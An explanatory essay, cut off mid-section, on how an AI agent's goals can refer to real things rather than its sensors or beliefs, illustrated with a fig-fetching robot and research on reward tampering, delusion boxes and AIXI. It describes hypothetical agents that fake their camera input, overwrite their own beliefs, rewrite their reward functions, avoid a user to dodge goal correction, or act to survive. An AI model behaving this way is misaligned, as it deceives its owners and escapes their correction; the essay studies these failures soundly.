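# How an AI's goals can refer to the actual world and not to its own model of it

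## Goals, concepts and the things they refer to

Reference is the relation between a word or thought and what it stands for. The word "fig" refers to a kind of fruit, and so does the thought of someone wondering whether the shop has any figs. Philosophers of mind and language have long tried to explain what makes this relation hold. The problem matters for artificial intelligence because an AI agent, like a person, pursues its goals by using an internal model of its surroundings, while its designers want the goals to concern the surroundings themselves.

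Take a household robot. The figs have run out, and its owner asks it to fetch some from the store. (Robots like this are barely on the market. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company that offers home cleaning by humanoid robot, and the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.)

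### What the robot has to work with

The robot is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions for the sake of their results. Its observations are the data from its sensors, mainly pixels from a camera. The cupboard door is shut, so the camera image is the same whether or not there are figs inside. The robot has to infer the contents from what it put away on Monday, what the owner has eaten since, and what the owner said this morning. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers in this way and never observes directly. The robot's latent variables belong to its world model, the part of the robot that represents how things are and predicts the effects of its actions.

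A world model leaves out most of the world. John Wentworth, in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, uses a street map of New York to show why this does little harm. The map omits potholes, water mains and the fronts of buildings, but a person can still reliably find the distance between two places by measuring between two marks on the map. Similarly, the robot's model of the store might include an aisle number and a probability that the figs are in stock, but nothing about the floor.

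The comparison of a model to a map and of the world to its territory goes back to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that a map "is not the territory it represents" but is useful if its structure is similar. Matthew Edney shows in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026) that later popularisers dropped the point about structure. The comparison is limited because a paper map has a reader who knows that the blue line means the river, while nobody sits inside a mind or a robot to read its world model.

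Several of the robot's latent variables involve figs, such as whether there are any in the cupboard, whether the store has them, and whether the ones in the bowl have gone soft. The robot's concept of figs is the internal state it uses in all of these cases, which might be a pattern of numbers in memory. Egan (2013) separates the physical state, which she calls the vehicle, from its content, which is what the state is about or represents as being the case. The concept's referent is the thing or kind of thing in the world that it stands for, and the owner hopes that this is the fruit.

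The word "concept" can also have a more demanding sense. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, suggests that current AI models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that this difference may be relevant to what people mean by "concept". The less demanding sense is enough for the fig errand.

To choose among plans, the robot also needs a way to rank outcomes. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can in expectation, which means on average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a plan *a*, the expected utility is

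EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *s* that the world model allows. Suppose that figs at home are worth 10. The corner shop has figs with probability 0.6 and the walk there costs 1; the market has them with probability 0.9 and the walk costs 3. The corner shop comes out at 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 and the market at 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, so the robot sets off for the market.

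The whole calculation happens inside the robot. As Wentworth points out, the agent's map defines the expectation, so U evaluates outcomes as the map describes them. Yet the goal is supposed to have a satisfaction condition, something that must be true in the world for the goal to succeed. Small differences in how the goal is worded can change this condition. If a neighbour drops off a box of figs while the robot is out, that satisfies the goal that there be figs in the kitchen but not the goal of fetching figs from the store.

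### Three places for the goal to attach

Even with the wording fixed as "figs in the kitchen", the number could attach to the camera image, to the robot's stored estimate that there are figs in the kitchen, or to the figs. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, sort agents in just this way. They draw a boundary between agent and environment, put environmental states on one side and internal states on the other, and let observations and actions cross between them. Then they ask which of these the utility function takes as its input. (Actions are a possible input too. Their example is a bot that cares only about twitching, and the shopping version would be a robot that values the walk.)

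The satisfaction conditions come apart as soon as something unusual happens in the kitchen:

| What happens | Does the image show figs? | Is the stored estimate high? | Are there figs in the kitchen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sets a bowl of figs on the counter, in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot knowingly holds a photograph of figs up to its camera | Yes | No | No |
| A memory fault sets the estimate to 0.99 while the camera faces a bare counter | No | Yes | No |
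| A neighbour puts figs in the shut cupboard while the robot is charging | No | No | Yes |

On most days only the case in the top row comes up, and then nobody can tell from the robot's behaviour which of the three goals it has. Xu and Hubinger observe that this is normal for many toy agents. In a simple enough test environment, each observation corresponds to exactly one state, so an agent that values the observation behaves the same as one that values the state. In a real kitchen, closed cupboards hide their contents, so one observation can correspond to several states. Which goal a designer should want the robot to have depends on how a capable agent would handle the cases in the lower rows.

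### The shopper's list and the detective's record

The robot's goal and its stored estimate can have the same content, that there are figs in the kitchen, but serve different purposes. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic illustration in *Intention* (1957), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* reprints. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If both say "butter" but the basket holds margarine, the shopper has made a mistake in what he did, and he corrects it by changing what is in the basket, not the word on his list. The detective has made a mistake in his record, so he should change the word.

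Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is supposed to conform to the world and is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, whereas the world is supposed to conform to a desire, which is satisfied if the world comes to be that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Anscombe's example concerned two ways of knowing what happens, by observing it and by intentionally doing it, and that the reading in terms of belief and desire dates from John Searle's work of 1975. The later reading is the one that fits the robot. Its estimate is a record, like a belief, and should change if it is high when the cupboard is bare. Its goal is like a shopping list, so if the kitchen has no figs, the kitchen should change. Like a detective who copied the shopping list into the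 notebook without looking in the basket, a robot that raised its own estimate to close the gap would make its record match its goal without changing the kitchen.

The metaphor of fit is a little ambiguous, because the world can fail to match a desire as well as a prediction. If an agent predicts that the market will have figs and also wants it to have them, an empty shelf matches neither state. The agent ought to correct the prediction afterwards, but in the case of the desire it ought to try to change the world. This difference comes from the role each state plays in the agent, and their content can be identical.

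Direction of fit therefore doesn't explain reference. The shopper and the detective can make a mistake with margarine only because "butter" on their lists already means butter. If the word on the shopper's list had meant margarine, he would have made no mistake. Likewise, the robot's concept has to be a concept of figs before anyone can ask whether its goal has been achieved or its estimate is accurate.

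### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked where symbols could get their meaning if nobody inside the system reads them. People still use Harnad's account of the problem. A symbol system, in Harnad's sense, combines tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the results, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as it is with the words in a book. Harnad compares such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols and never to a meaning. The standard reply was that the symbols get their meaning once somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the same task as explaining cognition, and that anyone who expects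 to do it by adding a camera to a finished symbol system badly underestimates the task.

Harnad's own proposal starts with the senses. The system keeps analog copies of what objects project onto its sensors, which let it tell inputs apart. It also learns to detect the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things it might confuse with them. Elementary names attach to these detectors, and further names are made by combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. Similarly, the fig robot could learn "fig" through its camera and "dried" through its gripper, and recognise a dried fig the first time it came across one.

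The detector connects the robot's word "fig" to something besides other words, but it is less clear that it connects the word to figs. The detector responds to the image an object projects onto the camera, and a good wax fig projects the same image as a ripe one. The detector alone therefore does not settle whether the word refers to figs or to anything that looks like a fig to this camera. Harnad would say that the features it uses are provisional, and that the system revises them when feedback shows it has confused two things. But then something has to make the feedback about fruit rather than appearances, which is the same problem again. Harnad himself denied that a sensory copy means its object, any more than the image in a camera does.

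Language models raise the problem again, since they learn from text and compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses this "vector grounding problem" and the several kinds of grounding that the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish within it, including sensorimotor and referential grounding. A robot with a camera and a gripper has more sensorimotor contact with figs than a text-only model does, but its goal needs referential grounding, and it would take an argument to show that the first kind provides the second. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) claims that text-trained systems circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because the people who wrote the text had perceptual contact with the world and any grounding in the model's output comes from them. If that is right, readers may be able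 to use a model's word "fig" perfectly well even though its meaning remains, in Harnad's terms, parasitic.

### The philosopher's question and the designer's

This bears on the philosophical question of what makes an internal state refer to figs, or to anything. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls the question of how thoughts can be about the outside world one of the deepest in contemporary philosophy and writes that there is still no widely accepted theory of how mental representations get their meaning. The main candidate theories explain meaning by a state's causes, its function, its place in a larger structure, or how an interpreter would make sense of the whole system.

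The robot's designer has a different question, which is how to build a system whose goal refers to what the designer intends. A complete theory of reference would not answer it. The owner might use the theory to conclude, correctly, that the robot's concept refers to purple things under kitchen lighting, but would still have to fix the problem. People can also sometimes succeed without a theory, as parents do when they send children out for figs.

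In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski describes a case in which the designer's question stays hard even though the system models the world well. Designers show the system labelled examples of people building bridges and of people doing other things, and the system learns a rule for sorting the physical situations in its model. The designers want a rule that identifies bridge-building. But a rule that identifies situations people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system fits the examples at least as well, whatever further labelled examples the designers add.

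The two questions do overlap when the designer checks whether the robot's goal concerns figs. That requires working out what the robot's concept refers to. The designer could look at what triggers the concept, what training rewarded, or how the concept connects to others, but any method assumes some answer to the philosopher's question.

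## Why a goal must concern the world and not the agent's beliefs about it

The robot's designer has to decide whether its goal should attach to the camera image, to the stored estimate or to the figs. There is a short argument for the figs:

1. The owner wants figs in the kitchen.
2. The image, the estimate and the figs can come apart.
3. A capable optimiser finds the cheapest way to raise whatever number its goal assigns.
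4. So a robot whose goal attaches to the image or the estimate can score highly without bringing any figs, and it will do so whenever that is the cheaper course.

The conclusion is conditional. Such a robot need not always cheat, but nothing in its goal counts against cheating.

### Does the owner want figs?

Someone could doubt even the first premise by arguing that the owner really wants the taste of figs and that fruit is just the usual way to get it. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tests this kind of idea. The machine could give people any experience they liked. They would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that they were floating in a tank. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and concluded that people want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. If so, the goal of writing a novel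 has a satisfaction condition outside the writer's head, which the machine doesn't meet.

A common reply is that some people would plug in. Others might refuse only because they distrust the machine or are attached to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the case by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about life outside preferred to stay.

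That is a real problem for Nozick's claim about what people value, but only a small one for the argument about the robot. People who would plug in want certain experiences of their own, and a photograph in front of the robot's camera doesn't give them those experiences. Even an owner who cares only about the taste of figs needs the robot to change something outside itself.

### When cheating is possible, and when it is cheaper

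The second premise matters only if the agent's actions can reach its camera or its memory. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a LessWrong post about utility functions for idealised agents, points out that the chess computer Deep Blue could not have blackmailed its programmers however much computing power it had, because it could act only within the game. A household robot, however, could reach its own camera with its arms. Its designers could lock away or encrypt the scoring equipment, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that such defences would hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

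The third premise is the least secure. The same commenter objects that cheating may be possible without being likely, since its likelihood depends on whether it is easier than the task. This is correct, and it is why the premise refers to the easiest way. But the premise also assumes that the agent searches widely among its options and has a model good enough to find the trick. A robot that has only learned a shopping routine might pass a photograph of figs every day without considering it as a way to cheat. So the premise describes what agents tend toward as their planning improves, and only experiments can show how far present-day models have moved toward it.

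### Three options for the afternoon

Suppose that it is noon, the kitchen has no figs, and the robot has time for one of three things before evening.

Option A is to go to the store. The robot has a 0.9 probability of coming home with figs, in which case the camera shows them and the robot believes they are there. Otherwise it comes home with nothing and knows it. Option B is to hang a picture of figs in front of the camera. The image is certain to show figs, but the robot remembers hanging the picture and doesn't believe there are any. Option C is to overwrite the stored estimate. The camera still shows a bare counter, but the robot is sure there are figs.

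| Option | Figs this evening | Image of figs this evening | Belief in figs this evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: go to the store | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: hang a picture | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: overwrite the estimate | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utility of an option equals its probability of success. Each column shows how one kind of robot scores the options. A robot that scores the image chooses B, which gets 1 against 0.9. A robot that scores its future belief chooses C by the same margin. Only the robot that scores its present forecast of the kitchen goes to the store.

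All nine numbers come from the same world model at noon and are accurate, so none of these robots has made a factual mistake. The robot that chooses C correctly predicts that there will be no figs in the evening, but its utility function takes as input the estimate it will have in the evening, which will be high.

The scores are close, though. If the tape fails one time in five, B scores 0.8, and the robot that scores the image goes to the store. It might bring home figs for years and then stop when the store's deliveries become unreliable or somebody buys better tape.

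The last column follows a rule. If an action leaves the robot's way of forming beliefs intact, and the robot updates those beliefs by the laws of probability, then its average future belief equals its present forecast:

E[P(figs | later observations)] = P(figs).

Under option A, the robot has a 0.9 probability of becoming certain that there are figs and a 0.1 probability of becoming certain that there are none, so its future belief in figs averages 0.9. Looking more often or from a better angle can't raise this average. A robot that scores its future belief and one that scores the world therefore agree about every option except those, like C, that interfere with how the robot forms beliefs.

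### An agent has only its model to go on

One objection is that the robot interacts with the world only through its model, so there can be no real difference between scoring the world and scoring a belief. The commenter who brought up Deep Blue makes a similar point, asking whether a machine would maximise the good of humanity or just the states of the transistors that implement a formula for it.

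The robot computes everything in the table internally, but planning with a model is different from having a goal about the model, just as someone who plans a walk with a map wants to reach the river and not the blue line on the map. The robot's model has a variable for whether there will be figs in the kitchen this evening. Because the robot is also in the kitchen, the model can have another variable for what the robot's memory will contain this evening. Option C sets the memory variable to 1 and leaves the fig variable at 0. Whether the robot goes out depends on which of these variables its utility function takes as input.

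Hibbard (2011) gives the example of his dogs in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He had only his mental model to consult, but he cared about the dogs themselves, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong about them.

A robot that scores outcomes by figs gives option C a score of zero, because it chooses at noon, using the model it has then. This holds even though, after option C, the robot will judge in the evening that all went well.

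An agent that scores the world its model forecasts can still have a wrong forecast. *Save the princess* and the formal papers mostly assume a good model, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that an agent with a bad one will fail in much simpler ways, as a person might who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. A robot with a goal about figs could still buy wax ones by mistake, but it would have failed by the standard of its own goal, whereas a robot with a goal about images of figs would succeed once it put up a picture of them.

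### The delusion box

Much of the formal work starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI considers every computable way an environment might produce its observations and rewards, gives simpler ones exponentially more weight at the start, and maximises the total reward it expects. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful for showing what a goal leads to when the agent's intelligence is not the limiting factor.

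*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives agents of this type a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function *d*. The environment produces an observation *o*, and the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first *d* leaves observations unchanged. Hanging a picture of figs in front of the camera amounts to choosing a *d* that turns every image into an image of figs.

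Ring and Orseau considered four agents that differ only in what they value and how they weight the future:

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that arrives with each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed test, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce observations that pass |
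| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently, since the box would keep out new information |

They work out how sure the reinforcement learner must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let *p* be the probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because it yields the maximum reward of 1 if it works. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), assuming the agent gets the maximum reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore worth more once *p* > 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that already earns 0.9 without the box will switch to it by the time it is about 91 per cent sure that the box exists.

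The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If the real errand takes ten steps and a convincing fake takes three, the agent will use the box once *p* exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than one per cent.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" with "arguments", not theorems. The result about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly concerns a version that already knows its environment. Avoiding the box also doesn't make an agent useful. The knowledge-seeking agent would leave its camera alone because real kitchens are unpredictable, but its goal doesn't specifically concern figs.

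A deluded reinforcement learner can still be dangerous. It has to falsify only its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also change the agent's code, then under reasonable conditions the agent acts exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. A robot that has hung up its picture would still lose reward if its owner took the picture down or switched the robot off.

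### Scoring the history or scoring the model

In the same year, Hibbard reports, Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learners would alter their environments to get rewards whether or not this served their designers' goals. Dewey's alternative, observation-utility maximisation, removes the reward signal. The agent instead applies its own utility function to its history, the full record of its actions and observations.

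This is an improvement, since the histories in which the robot hangs up a picture record that action, and the utility function can assign them zero utility. But someone has to anticipate the picture, and also the mirror and the television. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, notes that the agent would exploit any flaw in the instructions against cheating. Everitt and colleagues show that a safe scoring rule of this kind exists wherever some fixed way of acting reliably performs the task. The rule rewards only an agent that has acted in exactly that way. In their example, an agent on a small grid should push a diamond into a goal area, and the rule rewards it only for moving one step up, one step right and then stopping. They admit that programming the route directly would usually be easier. For the fig robot, the rule would also stop working once the store moved its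 figs to another aisle.

Hibbard's proposal is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then scores the states of that model:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*),

where *h* is the history, *q* is the learned model, and the sum runs over the possible sequences *z* of hidden states. If the only thing that matters is whether there are figs in the kitchen, this reduces to *u*(*h*) = P(figs | *h*, *q*). A history in which the robot hung a picture and bought nothing now scores close to zero without anyone having listed pictures as a trick, because the model itself predicts that hanging a picture doesn't produce fruit.

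To show that such an agent does not tamper with its observations, Hibbard built an environment with three yes-or-no variables that move through a fixed cycle, except that with probability 0.01 at each step one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and can replace what it sees with values it chooses. It scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third variable, which it never sees. The agent doesn't fake its observations because it would then have to guess from old data, and the occasional wrong values would make its guesses steadily worse.

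Hibbard argues from two examples like this one and doesn't claim a general proof. The first is a little unusual because the agent can only try to estimate the hidden variables, not affect them. It avoids distorting its observations because it needs the information in them, and Hibbard notes that this reason would disappear in a fully predictable environment once the agent had an accurate model. The fig robot has a more direct reason to ignore the picture, since the picture wouldn't put figs in the kitchen.

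### Tampering with the scorer

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can falsify the information that the reward function receives, or it can change the reward function itself.

They illustrate the first with a version of the diamond grid in which the agent sees only four squares at a time. By stepping on a certain tile it can add a fake diamond to its view, and they compare these fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens. A standard reinforcement learner scores best by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. (If the reward function has a camera of its own, the temptation is stronger, since the agent can fool that camera and keep its own view clear.)

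Their main remedy, which they credit to Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. It differs from the rule that chose option C in which model forms the beliefs. The agent uses its current model to work out what it should believe at each later time, given what it will have done and seen. At noon, the fig robot uses its model to predict that it will have overwritten its memory and that the counter will be bare, so it infers that there will be no figs, whatever the altered memory contains. The three options then score 0.9, 0 and 0, the same as when the robot scores the world.

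The same method deals with changes to the reward function. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up the rewards that its future reward functions will give. In another version of the grid, two tiles let the agent change how much diamonds and rocks are worth, so an ordinary learner sets both to +1 and collects both. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 2007, is for the agent to evaluate all future states by its current reward function. It then gains nothing directly from making its future reward function easier to satisfy.

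An agent whose goal concerns the world may still resist having that goal corrected. Suppose the agent starts with a mistaken reward function that favours rocks, and visiting the user would correct it to favour diamonds. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. A robot set on figs might likewise keep out of earshot of an owner who is about to ask for dates. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its present reward function were going to govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Attaching a goal to the world removes one motive for tampering, but whether the agent will let anyone change the goal depends on how it plans.

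These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also come from causal diagrams, which can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, so Everitt and colleagues write that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper.

### Why AIXI can value only its input

AIXI is difficult to adapt to Hibbard's kind of goal, such as bringing about figs instead of rewards, because of how it represents its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a computer program that takes the agent's actions and outputs predicted observations. To evaluate a plan, AIXI multiplies the reward in each possible observation sequence by that sequence's weight, which is the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs that output it.

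Suppose that two programs both predict an image of figs. One is 3 bits long and simulates a kitchen with figs in it. The other is 5 bits long and simulates a picture of figs on a stick. (Real programs would be vastly longer.) Their weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125, so the image has a total weight of 0.15625. AIXI's calculation uses only this total and ignores the fact that one program contains figs and the other does not. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the programs as black boxes for this reason. A designer can replace the reward with any other function of the observations, but the goal would still be about observations. Arbital's example is an AIXI that is supposed to make diamonds and has a webcam. If its goal is to see pictures of diamonds, it will have pictures of diamonds put in front of the webcam.

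Mennen's solution is to move the utility function inside the sum, so that it scores each program separately before AIXI adds up the weights. The kitchen program can then get 1 and the picture program 0. Mennen writes that this removes the danger of the agent hacking its own input. The utility function has to compute everything that happens in a given program and "decide how desirable it is". This is difficult, because the function would have to recognise figs in any program, whatever form they took there. Arbital gives the example of a program that predicts well because it simulates a universe whose inhabitants work out the predictions. To find any diamonds, the utility function would have to locate the inhabitants, decode their thoughts and look for a concept that resembled diamond.

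*Save the princess* proves that for every utility function of Mennen's kind, there is one defined on histories alone that leads to the same choices. In the example with two programs, the equivalent function would give the image of figs a value of 0.125/0.15625 = 0.8, the probability that the image comes from the program with figs in it. So a function of AIXI's input can, in principle, replace a goal about figs. But nobody could calculate the 0.8 without already knowing which program contains the figs. The result is therefore consistent with Arbital, because the limit is on what designers know how to write down.

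The post then proves that a universal agent with a "well-specified" utility function will not build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have already identified every environment in which a box is possible and assigned zero utility to using it, which leaves most of the problem unsolved. A commenter adds that if the real environment is at least as complex as the agent, no program in the mixture contains the environment's true state. The agent then has to rely on approximations, which it selects for how well they predict its sensory input, and there is no reason to expect these to be accurate about figs as well.

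Recent work has made the theory of such agents more general without removing this limit. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over histories, with or without rewards, and prove that an optimal policy exists. (Continuity rules out goals such as a single prize of 1 − 1/*t* for acting at time *t*, where it is always better to wait one more step.) Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the first part of a history. One reading is that the agent dies then. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the hypothesis may just not predict the rest, and examine a rule that then assumes the worst continuation. But their utility functions still take actions and observations as input, so an owner who wanted figs would have to work out which sequences of movements and images to prefer.

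### What makes the scored variable about figs

The fig robot is easier to deal with than AIXI because it has a single world model, with a variable that the table called "figs in the kitchen". The variable has no such label inside the robot. Suppose that this variable, F, actually stands for whatever makes the camera show figs. The forecast for F is then 0.9 under option A, 1 under option B and 0 under option C, so the robot chooses B and hangs up the picture. It does this even though F is a latent variable and the robot is scoring a forecast state of the world, as Hibbard recommends. Scoring the world gets figs into the kitchen only if the scored variable refers to figs.

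Hibbard was aware of this. The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function has to contain a specification that some algorithm later matches to a structure in the model. In the tiny environment, the specification was "the environment variable that is not observed", and the learned model had exactly one such variable, but another model might have had several or none. For agents in the physical world, Hibbard suggests specifying things by descriptions, images and sound recordings, and assumes that matching algorithms will be available. But a photograph of figs would be a risky specification for the robot, because it fits F as well as it fits the fruit.

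The belief-based rewards of Everitt and colleagues have the same gap. They point out that one model might record 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another records it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. They add that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. If the robot never cuts a fig open and never hears the owner complain, its model may use a single variable for wax figs and ripe ones. The designer could define the goal using that variable, but the model would have no variable for ripe figs alone.

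## Reference through causes and correlations

In *Brains in a vat* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagines an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill, and asks whether the ant has drawn Churchill. Most people would say it hasn't. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it wasn't trying to depict anyone. People can see the trail as Churchill, but in itself it doesn't represent him or anything else.

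A pattern in the robot's memory would therefore not be a concept of figs just because it resembled a fig. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, resemblance is also the wrong sort of relation, because it runs both ways. If the concept resembles a fig, the fig resembles the concept, but no fig represents the robot's concept. In an example from Dennis Stampe (1977), a photograph of Judy looks equally like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera, and it still would be if it had come out so badly that it looked like neither twin.

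The photograph has a causal connection with its subject that the ant's trail lacks. Causal theories of reference build on this difference. Suppose the robot's fig concept, F, fires when the robot takes something to be a fig. The simplest causal theory is that F refers to figs because figs make it fire.

### Carrying information

Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) made the idea precise with probabilities. A signal carries the information that there is a fig if

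P(fig | signal) = 1.

Dretske's example is a gas gauge, which carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if the probability of gas, given the reading, is 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought this requirement was a mistake. Real gauges stick, and no camera is perfect. But a lower threshold would be arbitrary. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask why it should be 0.95 and not 0.949.

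The strict condition also leaves no room for error. Smoke means fire in the sense that if there is smoke, there was a fire, and smoke can't be false. If F carried information about figs in this sense every time it fired, the robot could never mistake anything for a fig. Dretske therefore separated a concept's role from what it does on a particular occasion. Dretske's (1983) summary of his book *Knowledge and the flow of information* describes concepts as structures that have acquired an information-carrying role through learning. A belief is false when such a structure doesn't perform its role. The probability has to be 1 only during learning.

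### Figs or plastic figs

Suppose the owner also has a bowl of plastic figs. Over a year the robot looks at 100 real figs and 5 plastic ones. F fires for 95 of the real figs, 3 of the plastic ones and nothing else. We would ordinarily call the three plastic cases mistakes. But the plastic figs caused F to fire just as the real ones did, so a causal theorist needs a reason to deny that F means "fig or plastic fig" and was right all 98 times.

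Jerry Fodor gave this its usual name, the disjunction problem, in 1984 (a disjunction is a statement or category formed with "or"). The same move can be made for every apparent mistake, so a theory that allows it implies that no concept is ever wrong. Fodor also observed that correlation favours the disjunction. When F fires, the probability of a fig is 95/98, or about 0.97, while the probability of a fig or a plastic fig is 1.

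One reply, which goes back to Stampe, is to count only what makes F fire under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This would exclude plastic figs that fool the robot only at dusk. Fodor asked why F should then mean "fig" and not "fig in good light". And even if F means "fig" in good light, we still have to explain why it keeps that meaning at dusk, when it could mean "fig or plastic fig" instead.

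Dretske's learning period is another way to exclude plastic figs from what F means. If the trainer shows the robot only real figs during this period, any later firing of F for a plastic fig counts as an error. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. That is true of children, but engineers can stop a robot's training on a particular day. His other objection is harder to avoid. F would also have fired for a plastic fig if the trainer had slipped one in on the last day, so the robot learned "fig or plastic fig" just as much as it learned "fig". Appealing to the trainer's intention to teach it about figs makes the theory circular, because F then gets its meaning from the trainer's thoughts, and a theory of meaning was supposed to explain thoughts like those. A designer may not mind the circularity, but still needs the robot to put plastic figs back on the shelf, and the trainer's intentions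 won't make it do that.

### The fruit, the light and the pixels

Figs do better if we instead compare how likely each kind of thing is to trigger F. On Robert Rupert's 1999 theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a concept refers to the natural kind that is most effective at triggering it over the thinker's actual life. F fired for 95 per cent of the figs, 60 per cent of the plastic ones, and 93 per cent of the two together (98 out of 105). Figs have the highest rate, so on this theory F refers to figs and the three plastic cases are mistakes after all.

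However, a fig can affect F only by reflecting light into the camera, which produces an image. Suppose that F fires whenever the camera delivers a fig-like image and at no other time:

| What F might refer to | Probability that it is present, given that F fires | Probability that F fires, given that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Figs | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Figs or plastic figs | 1 | 0.93 |
| Fig-like images | 1 | 1 |

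No candidate beats the image in either column. This is the distance problem, or "distality problem". If the strongest correlation determined reference, F would refer to images, and a robot whose goal was to make F's referent present could hang up a picture without making a mistake. Rupert's theory may avoid this problem because it covers only natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances, which excludes images. But that also excludes bowls and cupboards, and the robot needs concepts of those too.

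Another partial solution relies on figs looking different from different angles. If no single image accounts for more than a tenth of the firings, figs score 0.97 in the first column and each image scores 0.1 or less. But the images taken together still score 1, and the first column is also the one where figs score lower than "figs or plastic figs".

Roche and Sober show that this conflict is general. They examined eight theories on which only probabilities and causal relations determine content (two of the eight were equivalent), and 240 hybrids that joined the theories' conditions with "and" or "or". Their tests were lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer on even one assignment of probabilities. Some theories could handle the disjunction problem and some the distance problem, but none could handle both. It also didn't help to use the correlation coefficient or mutual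 information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

One formula passes both tests. It squares a thing's probability given that the concept fires and subtracts the square of its probability beforehand. Roche and Sober find it strange-looking and can't say why the probabilities should be squared. The formula also fails a stricter test, in which both candidate causes make the concept more likely to fire, as figs and plastic figs do for the robot. Roche and Sober still think the approach deserves more work. But on the present evidence, a theory of reference probably needs something besides probabilities and the order of causes.

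### Concepts of things that don't exist

The owner's child asks the robot to leave a fig by the chimney for Santa Claus. The robot needs some concept of Santa Claus to understand the request, but he has never caused anything. Steve Petersen and John Wentworth raise this case in their dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Something that doesn't exist can't share information with a brain state, yet people often think about him.

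Causal theorists can say that such concepts are made of parts that have real causes. A concept of a unicorn, for example, might combine concepts of a horse and a horn. They can also appeal to laws, and say that unicorns would trigger the concept if there were any. But laws relate general properties, so the appeal to laws doesn't work for supposed individuals such as Santa Claus or Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once thought existed.

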